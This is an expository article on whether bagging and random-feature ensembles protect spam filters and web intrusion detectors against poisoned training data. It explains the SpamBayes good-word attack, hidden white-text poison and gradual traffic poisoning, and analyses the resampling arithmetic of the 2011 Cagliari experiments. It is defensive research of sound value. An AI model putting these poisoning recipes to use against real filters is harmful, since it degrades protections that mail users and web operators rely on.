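# Bagging and random feature subsets as defenses against poisoned training data

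## Poisoned training data and classifiers that vote

Bagging and the random subspace method are techniques for training many classifiers from one set of data and combining their answers. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, using rules that a learning algorithm has derived from examples whose class is already known. Both techniques were developed in the 1990s to improve accuracy. From 2008 onward, researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy studied whether combinations of classifiers also resist attacks better. One such attack is poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained classifier makes the errors the attacker wants.

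### How attackers reach the training data

The vocabulary of both spam and ordinary mail changes over time, so operators periodically retrain spam filters on recent messages. Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic or in requests to a web server, also need periodic retraining. Retraining gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that attacks during operation can reach the training data only if the operator keeps retraining the classifier.

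In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source email filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organization that retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on everyone's incoming mail. An attacker can add to that training set just by sending email. If the organization retrains on all the mail it receives, the attacker's messages are included automatically. If people label the messages by hand, they will correctly label the attacker's as spam, and the messages will still be included. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes does not guarantee protection either, because the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

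Poisoning differs from the more familiar test-time attack, in which the attacker alters the message or query to be classified and leaves the training data alone. For example, spammers misspell words that filters associate with spam, or add "good words", which are common in legitimate email and rare in spam. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the exact weight a filter gave to every word. Changing 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter, was enough to get all the spam through.

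Poisoners also use good words, but they do so to raise the spam scores that the filter gives those words. A spammer who pads a message with good words at test time relies on those scores already being low.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Poisoners can have either of two aims, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls availability and integrity. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, typically because it blocks legitimate items. An integrity attack makes the classifier let harmful items through.

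A spammer may want a filter to block legitimate mail, because a user who keeps finding real messages in the spam folder will probably switch the filter off and then receive the spam too. A company bidding for a contract might also want a filter to block its rivals' offers. Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on intrusion detection, drawn from earlier work on Autograph, a system that generates rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph marks it as infected. The machine then sends packets that resemble legitimate traffic to some service, and Autograph derives a rule that blocks the legitimate traffic.

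Huang and colleagues illustrate integrity attacks with their own attack on a detector of unusual traffic volumes in a large network. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and treated those directions as normal. During the training period, the attacker adds junk traffic along one route. Variation along that route grows, the detector learns to treat it as normal, and a later flood of traffic meant to knock out a service on the same route stands out less. The attacker can also build up the junk gradually. When it grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector's rate of missed attacks rose significantly within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to do the same damage but was harder to notice.

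### The attack on SpamBayes

The email attack of Nelson and colleagues is an availability attack, and its mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a spam score. If $s_w$ is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ the fraction of legitimate messages that contain it, the score before some smoothing is

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}.$$

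The filter gives each new message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of at most 150 of its words, chosen because their scores are furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the message score is 0.15 or lower, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

The attacker sends spam containing as many words as possible that might appear in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in ten legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is about 0.09. If the attacker adds 101 messages that all contain the word and are labeled as spam, the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.91. The score of a common word changes much less. A word found in 40% of legitimate mail and 10% of spam goes from 0.20 to about 0.23. Huang and colleagues note that rare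 words are the easiest to corrupt, but any one of them is less likely to appear in the next legitimate email. The attacker can get around this by including a whole dictionary, since most emails contain some rare words.

Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of real email, starting with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They let the attacker write the body of each attack message but not its header, and always labeled the attack messages as spam. A version of the attack that used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings, did more harm than one that used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues do not specify whether this figure includes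 messages marked unsure, which they consider nearly as bad for the user as messages marked spam.

The 1% refers to the number of messages, and the attack emails are very long. According to the paper, the Usenet attack at 2% of the messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. An attacker who controls 1% of the messages therefore controls far more than 1% of the text, and a defender who checked message length would have a good chance of noticing.

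Nelson and colleagues tried defending a spam filter by looking for suspicious messages. They trained small filters with and without each candidate message, and rejected the message if including it made the filter get noticeably more mail wrong. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not catch a narrower attack, in which the poisoned messages contain words that the attacker expects in one particular future email. Most of the damage is to the classification of that future email, so tests on existing mail show little effect. Guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the emails tested.

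### Bagging and the random subspace method

An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, whose outputs are combined. Nobody has to identify the poisoned messages to use an ensemble as a defense. The hope is that the poison will mislead some members but leave enough of the others unaffected.

An ensemble usually combines its members by majority vote or by averaging. In a majority vote, each member names a class and the class with the most votes wins. With more than two classes, this is usually called a plurality vote, because the winner may get less than half the votes. In averaging, each member gives a score and the ensemble uses the mean. The two methods can give different answers when a few members have extreme scores. If five members give a message spam scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, and anything above 0.5 counts as spam, the vote is three to two for legitimate, but the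 average is 0.54, which makes the message spam. Two badly misled members can therefore change the ensemble's answer under averaging even when they are outvoted.

Ensemble members trained by the same algorithm on the same data would usually be nearly identical, so combining them would achieve little. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, which makes the members differ by varying their training examples.

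1. From a training set of N examples, draw N examples at random with replacement, so that a given example may appear several times or not at all. The result is a bootstrap sample.
2. Train one member on that sample with the chosen learning algorithm.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the ensemble is large enough. Breiman used 50 members for most classification tests.
4. To classify a new item, run it through every member and take a vote. For numerical outputs, take the average.

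Breiman designed bagging to improve unstable learning algorithms, not to defend against attackers. An algorithm is unstable if a small change in the training data can produce a very different classifier. Decision trees, which classify an item by a sequence of questions about its features, are a standard example. Bagging cut their error rate by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set. It doesn't improve stable algorithms and can make them slightly worse.

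The random subspace method varies the features instead. A feature is one measured property of an item, such as whether an email contains a certain word. Ho (1998) used this method to build ensembles of decision trees in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*.

1. Choose a random subset of the features. Ho's main comparison used half of them.
2. Give every other feature a constant value, such as zero, in all the training examples.
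3. Train one member on all of these examples.
4. Repeat with new random subsets. Ho went up to 100 trees.
5. To classify a new item, let each member see only its own features, then average the members' class probabilities or take a vote.

The difference between the two procedures matters when some training examples are poisoned. Bagging may leave a poisoned message out of a member's training data, whereas the random subspace method trains every member on every poisoned message, using only some of the words in each.

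### Measuring detection at low false-positive rates

Most classifiers of this kind produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more spam, which raises the true-positive rate, but it also blocks more legitimate mail, which raises the false-positive rate. The detection curve, also known as the ROC curve, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the whole curve is a common summary of performance, but most of that area lies at false-positive rates no operator would accept, such as 40%.

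Biggio and colleagues therefore count the area only up to a false-positive rate of 10%:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{10\%}=\int_0^{0.1}\mathrm{TP}(\mathrm{FP})\,d\mathrm{FP}.$$

Here TP is the true-positive rate and FP is the false-positive rate. A perfect detector scores 0.1 and random guessing scores 0.005. Dividing the score by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, which is easier to read. AUC1% is the same measure cut off at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a maximum of 0.01.

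Spam filtering uses the cut-off because losing a legitimate email does much more harm than seeing an unwanted one. A low false-positive rate matters even more for intrusion detectors because of the volume of traffic they check. On a website with a million harmless requests a day, a detector would raise 100,000 false alarms a day at a 10% false-positive rate, and 10,000 at 1%.

Both measures depend only on how the detector ranks items. If a poisoning attack raised every message's score without changing the ranking, AUC10% would stay the same, even though a filter with fixed thresholds might block a lot of legitimate mail. A fall in AUC10% means the attack has mixed up the order of spam and legitimate messages, which no new threshold can undo. The 36% for SpamBayes is an error rate, so it does not translate into a loss of AUC10%.

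### The Cagliari papers, 2008 to 2011

The Cagliari group's early work on ensembles dealt with evasion. In 2008 the group analyzed ways of combining several classifiers with some randomness, to keep an attacker from learning enough about a classifier to evade it. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) presented mathematical models of two strategies then in use for constructing ensembles, and tested them on SpamAssassin, another open-source spam filter. Other researchers had already argued that an ensemble should be harder to evade because the attacker has to fool several classifiers at once, but there was little evidence for this.

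Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, asked whether bagging and the random subspace method spread a linear spam filter's weights more evenly over its features, so that a spammer would have to change more words to get a message through. They extended the experiments in a journal article the same year, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) turned to poisoning in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier and tested bagging on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector.

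These papers are easy to mix up because their authors, methods and applications overlap. The 2010 experiments, including those with random feature subsets, examined test-time attacks on filters trained on untampered data, while the 2011 bagging paper tested poisoning. The 2010 results are therefore not direct evidence about poisoned training data, even when the ensemble used bagging.

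## What resampling does to a few poisoned examples

Bagging could weaken a poisoning attack by leaving the poisoned examples out of some ensemble members' training data. How often that happens depends only on the total number of examples, the number of poisoned ones and the size of each bootstrap sample, so it can be calculated without an experiment.

### How many members one example reaches

Suppose a training set has $n$ examples and each bootstrap sample consists of $n$ draws. A single draw misses a particular example with probability $1-1/n$. The draws are independent, so the whole sample misses the example with probability

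$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.368.$$

The example therefore appears in about 63.2% of samples. It appears exactly once in 36.8% of all samples, twice in 18.4%, and three or more times in 8.0%.

In an ensemble of 50 members, one poisoned example is in the training data of about 32 members on average, and has about a 96% chance of being in the training data of more than half of all members. Training more members doesn't help, because the proportion affected tends toward 63.2%.

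With some learning algorithms, one poisoned example in a member's sample is enough to mislead that member. A nearest-neighbor classifier, for example, gives each new item the class of the most similar training example. If an attacker plants a mislabeled example closer to some future email than anything else in the training set, a single classifier gets that email wrong. With bagging, the 63.2% of members whose samples include the planted example also get it wrong, and in a large ensemble they win the vote. For the same reason, bagging with full-size samples gives no improvement over a single nearest-neighbor classifier on clean data, a result that *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers* (2011) credits to Hall and Samworth.

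### The share of poison in each sample

Most attackers add more than one example. If $p$ of the $n$ training examples are poisoned, each draw has probability $p/n$ of picking a poisoned one. A sample of $k$ draws then contains $kp/n$ poisoned draws on average, so for any sample size the expected poisoned share is $p/n$, the same as in the whole training set.

The share varies from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of

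$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{n}\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)}.$$

If 2,500 of 12,500 training emails are poisoned, each member's sample is 20% poison on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.36 percentage points. The least poisoned of 50 members would typically still have about 19.2%. All the members therefore face practically the same attack as a single filter would, and the probability that a given member gets no poison is about $10^{-1211}$.

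In smaller attacks, the number of poisoned draws varies more relative to its average. With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, a full-size sample contains 10 poisoned draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Some members therefore get two or three times as many poisoned draws as others, but almost none get zero.

### Drawing smaller samples

Members do escape if each one trains on few enough examples. All $k$ draws have to miss all $p$ poisoned examples, which happens with probability

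$$\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)^k\approx e^{-kp/n}.$$

The approximation is accurate when poison is a small part of the training set. More than half the members are expected to be clean only if $kp/n$ is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. In ordinary bagging $k=n$, so the condition becomes $p<0.693$, which even one poisoned example violates.

The percentages below are the expected share of clean members for a training set of 10,000 examples. The last column gives the largest number of poisoned examples that still leaves most members clean.

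| Draws per member | 1 poisoned | 5 poisoned | 20 poisoned | 100 poisoned | Most members clean up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.7% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 81.9% | 36.8% | 1.8% | almost 0% | 3 |
| 500 | 95.1% | 77.9% | 36.8% | 0.7% | 13 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.8% | 340 |

Bagging makes the nearest-neighbor classifier harder to attack. With 2,000 draws per member, one planted example appears in only 18% of the samples, so to win the vote, the attacker has to plant the four training examples nearest to the target email. With 100 draws per member, the attacker has to plant the nearest 70.

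Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, deliberately used samples this small. In one setting, each member trained on 100 draws from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. If an attacker alters 100 of those images, about 85% of the members draw none of them. Jia and colleagues used this kind of calculation to prove that a prediction stays the same as long as the attacker alters no more than a certain number of training examples.

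A member trained on 100 examples is usually less accurate than one trained on 60,000, and a clean majority can still lose the vote if too many of its members are wrong. Suppose 60% of the members are clean, 90% of those classify an email correctly, and every poisoned member gets it wrong. The correct class then receives 54% of the votes. If only 80% of the clean members are right, it receives 48% and loses.

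Against large attacks, each member's sample must be very small to keep most members clean. The attack on SpamBayes added 101 messages to 10,000, which would limit each member to 68 emails. With 2,500 poisoned emails among 12,500, the limit is three.

### Why bagging leaves a mean unchanged

So if ordinary bagging protects against an attack of any size, it must do so even though nearly all its members have seen poison. The usual explanation of bagging's accuracy on clean data divides a classifier's errors into bias, which pushes in the same direction whatever the training set, and variance, which changes from one training set to another. Averaging many classifiers reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged. If the classifiers' errors were independent, averaging $B$ of them would divide the variance by $B$. Bagged members learn from overlapping data, so their errors are correlated and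 the reduction is smaller.

Breiman considered instability essential to bagging because members trained with an unstable algorithm disagree with one another, and averaging can cancel those differences. Poison that pushes every member in the same direction acts like bias, which averaging does not remove.

The mean of a list of numbers shows this most clearly. Let $w_i$ be the number of times that example $i$ appears in a sample of $k$ draws. The sample's mean is

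$$\bar{x}^{*}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i.$$

Each $w_i$ is $k/n$ on average, so the expected value of $\bar{x}^{*}$ is the mean of the original list. Suppose the list contains 99 zeros and one poisoned value of 1,000, so its mean is 10. Some bootstrap samples miss the poisoned value and have a mean of 0, while others contain it two or three times and have a mean of 20 or 30. Over many samples, these means average out to 10.

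Smaller samples do not change this average either. With 20 draws instead of 100, about 82% of the samples miss the poisoned value, but those that include it once have a mean of 50, and the overall average is still 10. But the median of the sample means is now 0, because most of the samples are clean.

A spam filter's word counts behave much like means. In the SpamBayes example, the attack raised a rare word's score to about 0.91. In bootstrap samples of the same mail, the score would mostly range from 0.86 to 0.96, and its average would stay at about 0.91. Bagging therefore does almost nothing to repair the score. The complete filter is less predictable, because small changes in the scores can lead members to base their answers on different words.

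Friedman and Hall (2007) generalized the point about means by splitting an estimate into linear and nonlinear parts. For very large samples, bagging reduces the variance of the nonlinear parts and leaves the linear part alone. Tests on real learning algorithms fit this reasonably well. *An Empirical Study of Bagging Predictors for Different Learning Algorithms* (Liang, Zhu and Zhang, 2011) found bagging statistically better than most single classifiers, but not nearest neighbor or naive Bayes. Naive Bayes adds up evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, and many spam filters are close relatives of it. Some earlier experiments found that bagging improved naive Bayes, so its stability doesn't rule out a benefit.

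### Grandvalet's argument about influence

Variance reduction cannot explain everything bagging does. Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, proposed looking at individual training examples instead. In many learning algorithms, a few examples, which statisticians call leverage points, affect the result far more than the rest. Grandvalet argued that bagging reduces their influence and increases that of the other examples. Whether this improves predictions depends on whether the influential examples were good or bad.

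Grandvalet worked mainly with regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. For many regression methods, the fitted values $\hat{f}$ are a fixed matrix $S$ times the observed values $y$. The diagonal entry

$$S_{ii}=\frac{\partial \hat{f}(x_i)}{\partial y_i}$$

measures how far the prediction at example $i$ moves when that example's own observed value changes by one unit. An entry close to 1 means that the fitted curve follows the example almost wherever it goes.

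In one demonstration, Grandvalet fitted a smooth curve to data with an isolated point at one edge, which had a leverage of 0.97. The point was absent from about 37% of the bootstrap samples and had no influence there. In the other samples its leverage was about the same as before, even when the point appeared several times. Averaging over all the samples therefore multiplied its leverage by about 0.63, reducing it to roughly 0.61.

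Grandvalet checked that bagging's effect came from the examples missing from each bootstrap sample. Keeping only one copy of each repeated example gave nearly the same curve as ordinary bagging. Giving the missing examples a small weight, on average less than a tenth of a normal example's, produced a curve closer to the one without bagging. Drawing 63% of the examples without replacement also worked about as well as drawing a bootstrap sample.

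The 37% of samples that miss an example are too few to decide a majority vote, but they can reduce the example's effect on an average when it strongly affects the other members. This does not contradict the calculation for the mean. There, a value that appears twice in a sample has twice the influence, which makes up for the samples that miss it. But a second copy of a point hardly changes a flexible curve that already passes through it, so it doesn't make up for the missing samples in the same way.

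The same demonstration also included two outliers close together. A bootstrap sample misses both with a probability of only about 14%, so bagging left them with 86% of their combined influence. For a cluster of $m$ similar points, the remaining fraction is about

$$1-e^{-m}.$$

The chance that a bootstrap sample contains at least one poisoned point is 95% when there are three such points and over 99% when there are five. This is a serious problem for bagging as a defense, because attackers have good reason to send similar examples. The 101 messages in the SpamBayes attack all carried the same list of words. Any one of them would be missing from 37% of the samples, but almost every sample would contain dozens of others with the same effect.

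The Cagliari group argued for bagging on the grounds that poisoned examples are outliers. An attacker who controls little of the training data needs each example to have a large effect, and an example that resembles ordinary data will have little effect. The argument is plausible, but according to Grandvalet's result, bagging protects best against outliers that are isolated from each other as well as from the clean data.

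Hall and Turlach tested bagging on data with outliers in their 1998 paper, *Bagging in the Presence of Outliers*. Their experiment, on a simple task, also suggested that bagging reduces the outliers' influence. Neither they nor Grandvalet considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

### When equalizing influence hurts

Grandvalet's simplest experiment shows both outcomes. Each trial drew 20 numbers from a mixture of two bell curves centered on zero, one ten times as wide as the other, and estimated the center. The table gives the variance of the estimates over 1,000 trials, so lower is better.

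| Share of numbers expected from the wide curve | Mean, with or without bagging | Median | Bagged median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 20% | 1.062 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 3.565 | 1.121 | 1.544 |
| 100% | 5.020 | 6.933 | 6.143 |

The median of 20 numbers is the average of the middle two, however far away the others are. Bagging gives some weight to their neighbors. At low contamination those neighbors are usually good data, and the bagged median is slightly more accurate. At 70% contamination many of them come from the wide curve, and bagging raises the median's variance by more than a third.

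With 20% contamination, replacing the mean with the median cut the variance by about 90%, while bagging the mean did not reduce it. The contamination was also symmetric, so it spread the estimates out without biasing them, whereas an attacker would put all the bad values on one side.

The regression experiments used 250 simulated training sets, each with 60 examples and 30 features. Bagging roughly halved the spread of the leverage values, both for ordinary linear regression on all the features and for subset selection, which first picks a few features and then fits a line to them. Bagging made ordinary regression less accurate, because that method already had the lowest possible variance among unbiased linear estimates for this kind of data. But it made subset selection more accurate by cutting the variance from 0.7 to 0.2. Without bagging, a handful of examples largely determined which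 feature the method chose. With bagging, more examples influenced the choice, because no example could be in every bootstrap sample.

Grandvalet then corrupted one observed value at a time. Bagging helped a lot when the corrupted example was among the most influential. When the example was among the least influential, bagging made ordinary regression much worse and subset selection slightly worse. On average over all the examples, bagging hurt ordinary regression slightly and helped subset selection.

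A security classifier can also depend on unusual examples that are genuine. If the training data contain only one message from a new spam campaign, about 37% of the bagged members are trained without it, and bagging cannot distinguish that message from an attacker's.

Grandvalet was cautious about recommending bagging for contaminated data because it weakens influential examples without removing them and does little against clusters of them. Bagging can also reduce the number of bad examples a method tolerates, because it gives more weight to examples the method would otherwise have ignored. For linear predictors, Grandvalet recommended the established methods of robust statistics, which limit the effect of outliers directly. Bagging was more attractive for nonlinear predictors, where finding the influential examples can take a lot of computation.

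### Microbagging

In *Microbagging Estimators*, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) built an ensemble of classifiers, each trained on one example from each of two classes, the smallest training set from which a classifier can learn to separate them. They wanted to improve on the support vector machine, or SVM, which places the boundary between two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. The training points closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine where it goes, which makes SVMs sensitive to noisy data. Grandvalet's equalizing effect suggested that bagging could reduce this sensitivity.

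For one spam message $x_i$ and one legitimate message $x_j$, the boundary with the widest gap runs halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. If $m_{ij}$ is the midpoint, the function

$$f_{ij}(x)=\frac{2\,(x_i-x_j)\cdot(x-m_{ij})}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}$$

equals 1 at the spam message, −1 at the legitimate one and 0 on the boundary. Microbagging averages the separators for all possible pairs. There is no random sampling, and nobody has to train the members one by one, because the distances between the training points determine the weights in the final classifier.

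In a training set, 5,000 legitimate messages, 5,000 ordinary spam messages and 101 attack messages labeled as spam form about 25.5 million pairs, and only 2% of them include an attack message. But microbagging averages the pairs' scores instead of counting votes, and in the formula above a pair's score changes faster the closer together its two points are, so a pair ten times closer has a separator ten times as steep. An attacker who can place spam-labeled examples right beside legitimate ones could therefore gain much more than 2% of the influence.

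Nelson and colleagues compared microbagging with ordinary SVMs and with robust SVMs, which tolerate noise better, on several data sets. Random noise is easier to average away than deliberate poison. A simpler relative of microbagging, which omits the division by squared distance, illustrates this. Averaging over the pairs then gives a classifier that depends only on the difference between the two classes' means. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that a classifier of this type avoids failures that small amounts of label noise can cause in standard methods. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels in two equally large classes shrinks the expected difference between the means by a fifth but keeps its direction, whereas an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also change the direction.

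## The protection measured on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector in 2011

In 2011, Biggio and colleagues found that bagging helped protect two detectors against poisoning, although the arithmetic of resampling gives little reason to expect it to withstand an attacker who adds hundreds of similar examples. One detector was the text classifier used in several open-source spam filters, which they poisoned to make it block legitimate email. The other checked requests to a university web server, and they poisoned it to make it let intrusions through.

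### The spam filter and its poison

The spam classifier uses the method that Robinson set out in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, and which SpamBayes, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin all adopted. It starts from the word score $P(w)$ described earlier, which compares how often a word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then smooths the score, because a word that has appeared in only one or two emails is weak evidence:

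$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+n\,P(w)}{s+n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training emails that contain the word, $x$ is the score assumed for a word never seen before, and $s$ is the strength of that assumption. Robinson suggested starting with $s=1$ and $x=0.5$. A word seen in one spam email and no legitimate ones then scores 0.75 instead of 1.

To score a whole message, the classifier combines its word scores using Fisher's method, a standard way of combining probabilities from several tests. This gives two numbers. $H$ is close to 0 when the message has many words typical of legitimate mail, and $S$ is close to 0 when it has many words typical of spam. The message score is

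$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2},$$

which is near 0 for legitimate mail and near 1 for spam. If someone forwards a spam email to a friend to discuss it, the message contains strong evidence both ways, so $H$ and $S$ are both near 0 and the score is near 0.5.

Biggio and colleagues used the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 in order of arrival and tested on the other 65,419, much as a real filter learns from past mail to classify new mail. SpamAssassin found 366,709 different words and other tokens in the training emails. To save computation, the researchers kept the 20,000 that best separated the two classes and recorded only whether each appeared in an email. Each ensemble averaged the scores of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 members.

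Biggio and colleagues adapted the good-word poisoning attack by Nelson and colleagues. They made each poisoned email by copying a random spam email from the training set and adding randomly chosen good words. A spammer could hide such words as white text on a white background. The recipient would see an ordinary spam email and report it, and the filter would learn to treat the hidden words as signs of spam.

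The experiment covered poison levels from 0 to 20% in steps of two percentage points. At 20%, the training set held 2,500 poisoned emails and the 10,000 original ones. The attacker was assumed to know every good word the classifier used, but still needed up to about 5,000 of them in each poisoned email to make the single classifier completely useless at 20% poison.

Almost all of the attack's effect comes from the good words. Robinson's word score uses the fraction of emails in each class that contain the word, so sending more spam does not by itself raise any score. Because the poisoned emails are copies of random spam, words typical of spam stay about as frequent in that class as before.

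As a rough estimate, suppose the attacker drew the good words from the classifier's 20,000 features, and a third of the original training emails were legitimate, as in the corpus as a whole. Each good word would then be in at least a quarter of the poisoned emails. At 20% poison, that is at least 625 emails, or 6.8% of all the training spam. Any good word found in less than 6.8% of legitimate mail would have a score above 0.5, so the filter would treat it as a sign of spam.

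### The web detector and its poison

A detector that compares traffic with a list of known attacks cannot recognize a new kind of attack (Ariu and Giacinto, 2010, *HMMPayl*). The alternative is to learn what legitimate traffic looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. *HMM-Web* (Corona, Ariu and Giacinto, 2009) does this for web applications, which are programs that build web pages from the user's input. The input arrives as a query made of attributes and values, such as a search term and a page number. Many intrusions exploit an application's failure to check this input properly.

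HMM-Web uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of symbols as the output of a system that moves between a few unobserved states. It has three sets of probabilities: $\pi_i$ for starting in state $i$, $a_{ij}$ for moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $b_i(q)$ for producing symbol $q$ while in state $i$. The likelihood of a query $q_1,\dots,q_T$ is the sum over all possible paths $z_1,\dots,z_T$ through the states:

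$$P(q_1,\dots,q_T)=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\pi_{z_1}b_{z_1}(q_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}a_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,b_{z_t}(q_t).$$

Training adjusts the probabilities step by step to make the training queries more likely. The detector then flags queries with a low likelihood.

Biggio and colleagues used a simplified version with two states. Attributes and values alternate in a query, so they set one state's starting symbol probabilities from the symbols in odd positions in the training queries, and the other state's from those in even positions. They set the starting probabilities of moving between the states at random.

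Their data came from the main web application on their university's server, which received 69,001 queries in eight months. They identified 296 of these as attempted intrusions. They trained the detector on the first 10,000 legitimate queries and tested it on the other 58,705 and all 296 intrusions. The ensembles had 3, 5, 10 or 20 models and again used a simple average. The paper doesn't specify whether this was an average of likelihoods or of their logarithms. The two methods can rank queries differently. If two models give a query likelihoods of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-12}$, the first almost entirely determines the average likelihood, whereas the average of the logarithms corresponds to a likelihood of $10^{-8}$.

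The poisoned queries contained only pairs of neighboring symbols that never occurred in legitimate queries but might occur in intrusions. Very few were enough to damage the detector, so the experiment covered poison levels from 0 to 2% in steps of 0.2 percentage points. The 2% level meant adding about 204 poisoned queries to the 10,000 legitimate ones.

The same detector was very robust when Biggio and colleagues added random sequences or real intrusions to the training data instead. They did not explain the difference, but the model's structure may explain it. Many intrusions probably contain both ordinary and strange pairs of symbols, so only part of each one makes other intrusions look more normal. Random sequences are unlikely to match the strange parts of real intrusions. The designed poison consisted entirely of pairs that were new to the model and that an intruder might use. If a few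 such queries raise the probability of an unusual transition from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an intrusion that uses it twice becomes 10,000 times as likely under the model.

HMM-Web's designers had considered attacks that accidentally end up in the training data. An operator who tested the simplified detector only against this kind of contamination would have concluded that it was safe.

### Bagging's gain under attack

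Biggio and colleagues measured the spam filter by the area under its ROC curve up to a 10% false-positive rate (AUC10%). For the web detector they used a 1% limit (AUC1%), because they considered higher false-positive rates unacceptable for intrusion detection. The web server averaged fewer than 300 queries a day, so even a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day. They divided each area by its false-positive limit, so a perfect detector scored 1.

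Without poison, the bagged ensembles did only slightly better than the single classifiers. Performance fell as the amount of poison grew, but under attack the ensembles did significantly better than the single classifiers in both tasks. The gain was marked where the poison had seriously damaged the single classifier, for example at 8 to 10% poison in the spam experiment. Bagging did require training and running several classifiers instead of one.

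Adding ensemble members significantly improved performance under attack in the spam experiment, but not in the web experiment. Weighted bagging, which draws unusual examples less often, did better than ordinary bagging in both tasks.

Biggio and colleagues reported their results only as curves, with no statistical test. They averaged five runs, generating new poison for each, and described the standard deviations as negligible. A lucky choice of poisoned examples is therefore unlikely to have produced the gain. But every run used the same original emails or queries, so the small deviations do not show how much the result would vary with other data.

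### How much poison each member received

With bootstrap samples as large as the training set, practically no member could have avoided the poisoned data, so the gain is hard to attribute to unpoisoned members. The table gives the amounts of poisoned data that about 95% of members would receive.

| Experiment and poison level | Poisoned examples in training set | Poisoned draws per member | Poisoned share per member |
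|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 0.2% | 20 | 11 to 29 | 0.11% to 0.29% |
| Web, 2% | 204 | 176 to 232 | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Spam, 10% | 1,111 | 1,048 to 1,174 | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| Spam, 20% | 2,500 | 2,411 to 2,589 | 19.3% to 20.7% |

Even in the smallest web attack, an ensemble member had about a two-in-a-billion chance of avoiding all 20 poisoned queries. In the spam experiment at 10% poison, the share of poison in most members' training data was within 0.6 percentage points of the single classifier's, less than a third of the gap to the next poison level tested.

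Differences in the amount of poison each member received also fail to explain why adding members helped in the spam experiment but made no significant difference in the web experiment. The members in the spam experiment received nearly equal amounts. In the smallest web attack, some members received more than twice as much as others, so a larger ensemble had differences to average out.

Biggio and colleagues had expected bagging to help because it reduces the influence of outliers. This argument is weaker when the outliers are similar, because a bootstrap sample that misses one will usually contain others. Under the assumptions used above, when 10% of the training set is poisoned, each good word appears in at least 278 poisoned emails, so practically every classifier in the ensemble would learn from more than a hundred of them. The web poison was also repetitive. The legitimate queries and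 the intrusions together contained only 205 different pairs of neighboring symbols, and the attacker had to use pairs that did not appear in the legitimate queries.

The members' training sets in the 2011 study overlapped heavily, so the gain can't be explained by dividing the training data into smaller subsets, which makes an attacker use more poison to compromise all the classifiers. Some later defenses do divide the data this way, and a textbook published by eCampusOntario cites the study as an example of the approach. The guarantee that Jia and colleagues later proved for bagging can't explain the gain either, because it depends on many members drawing no poison.

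### Variance as an explanation

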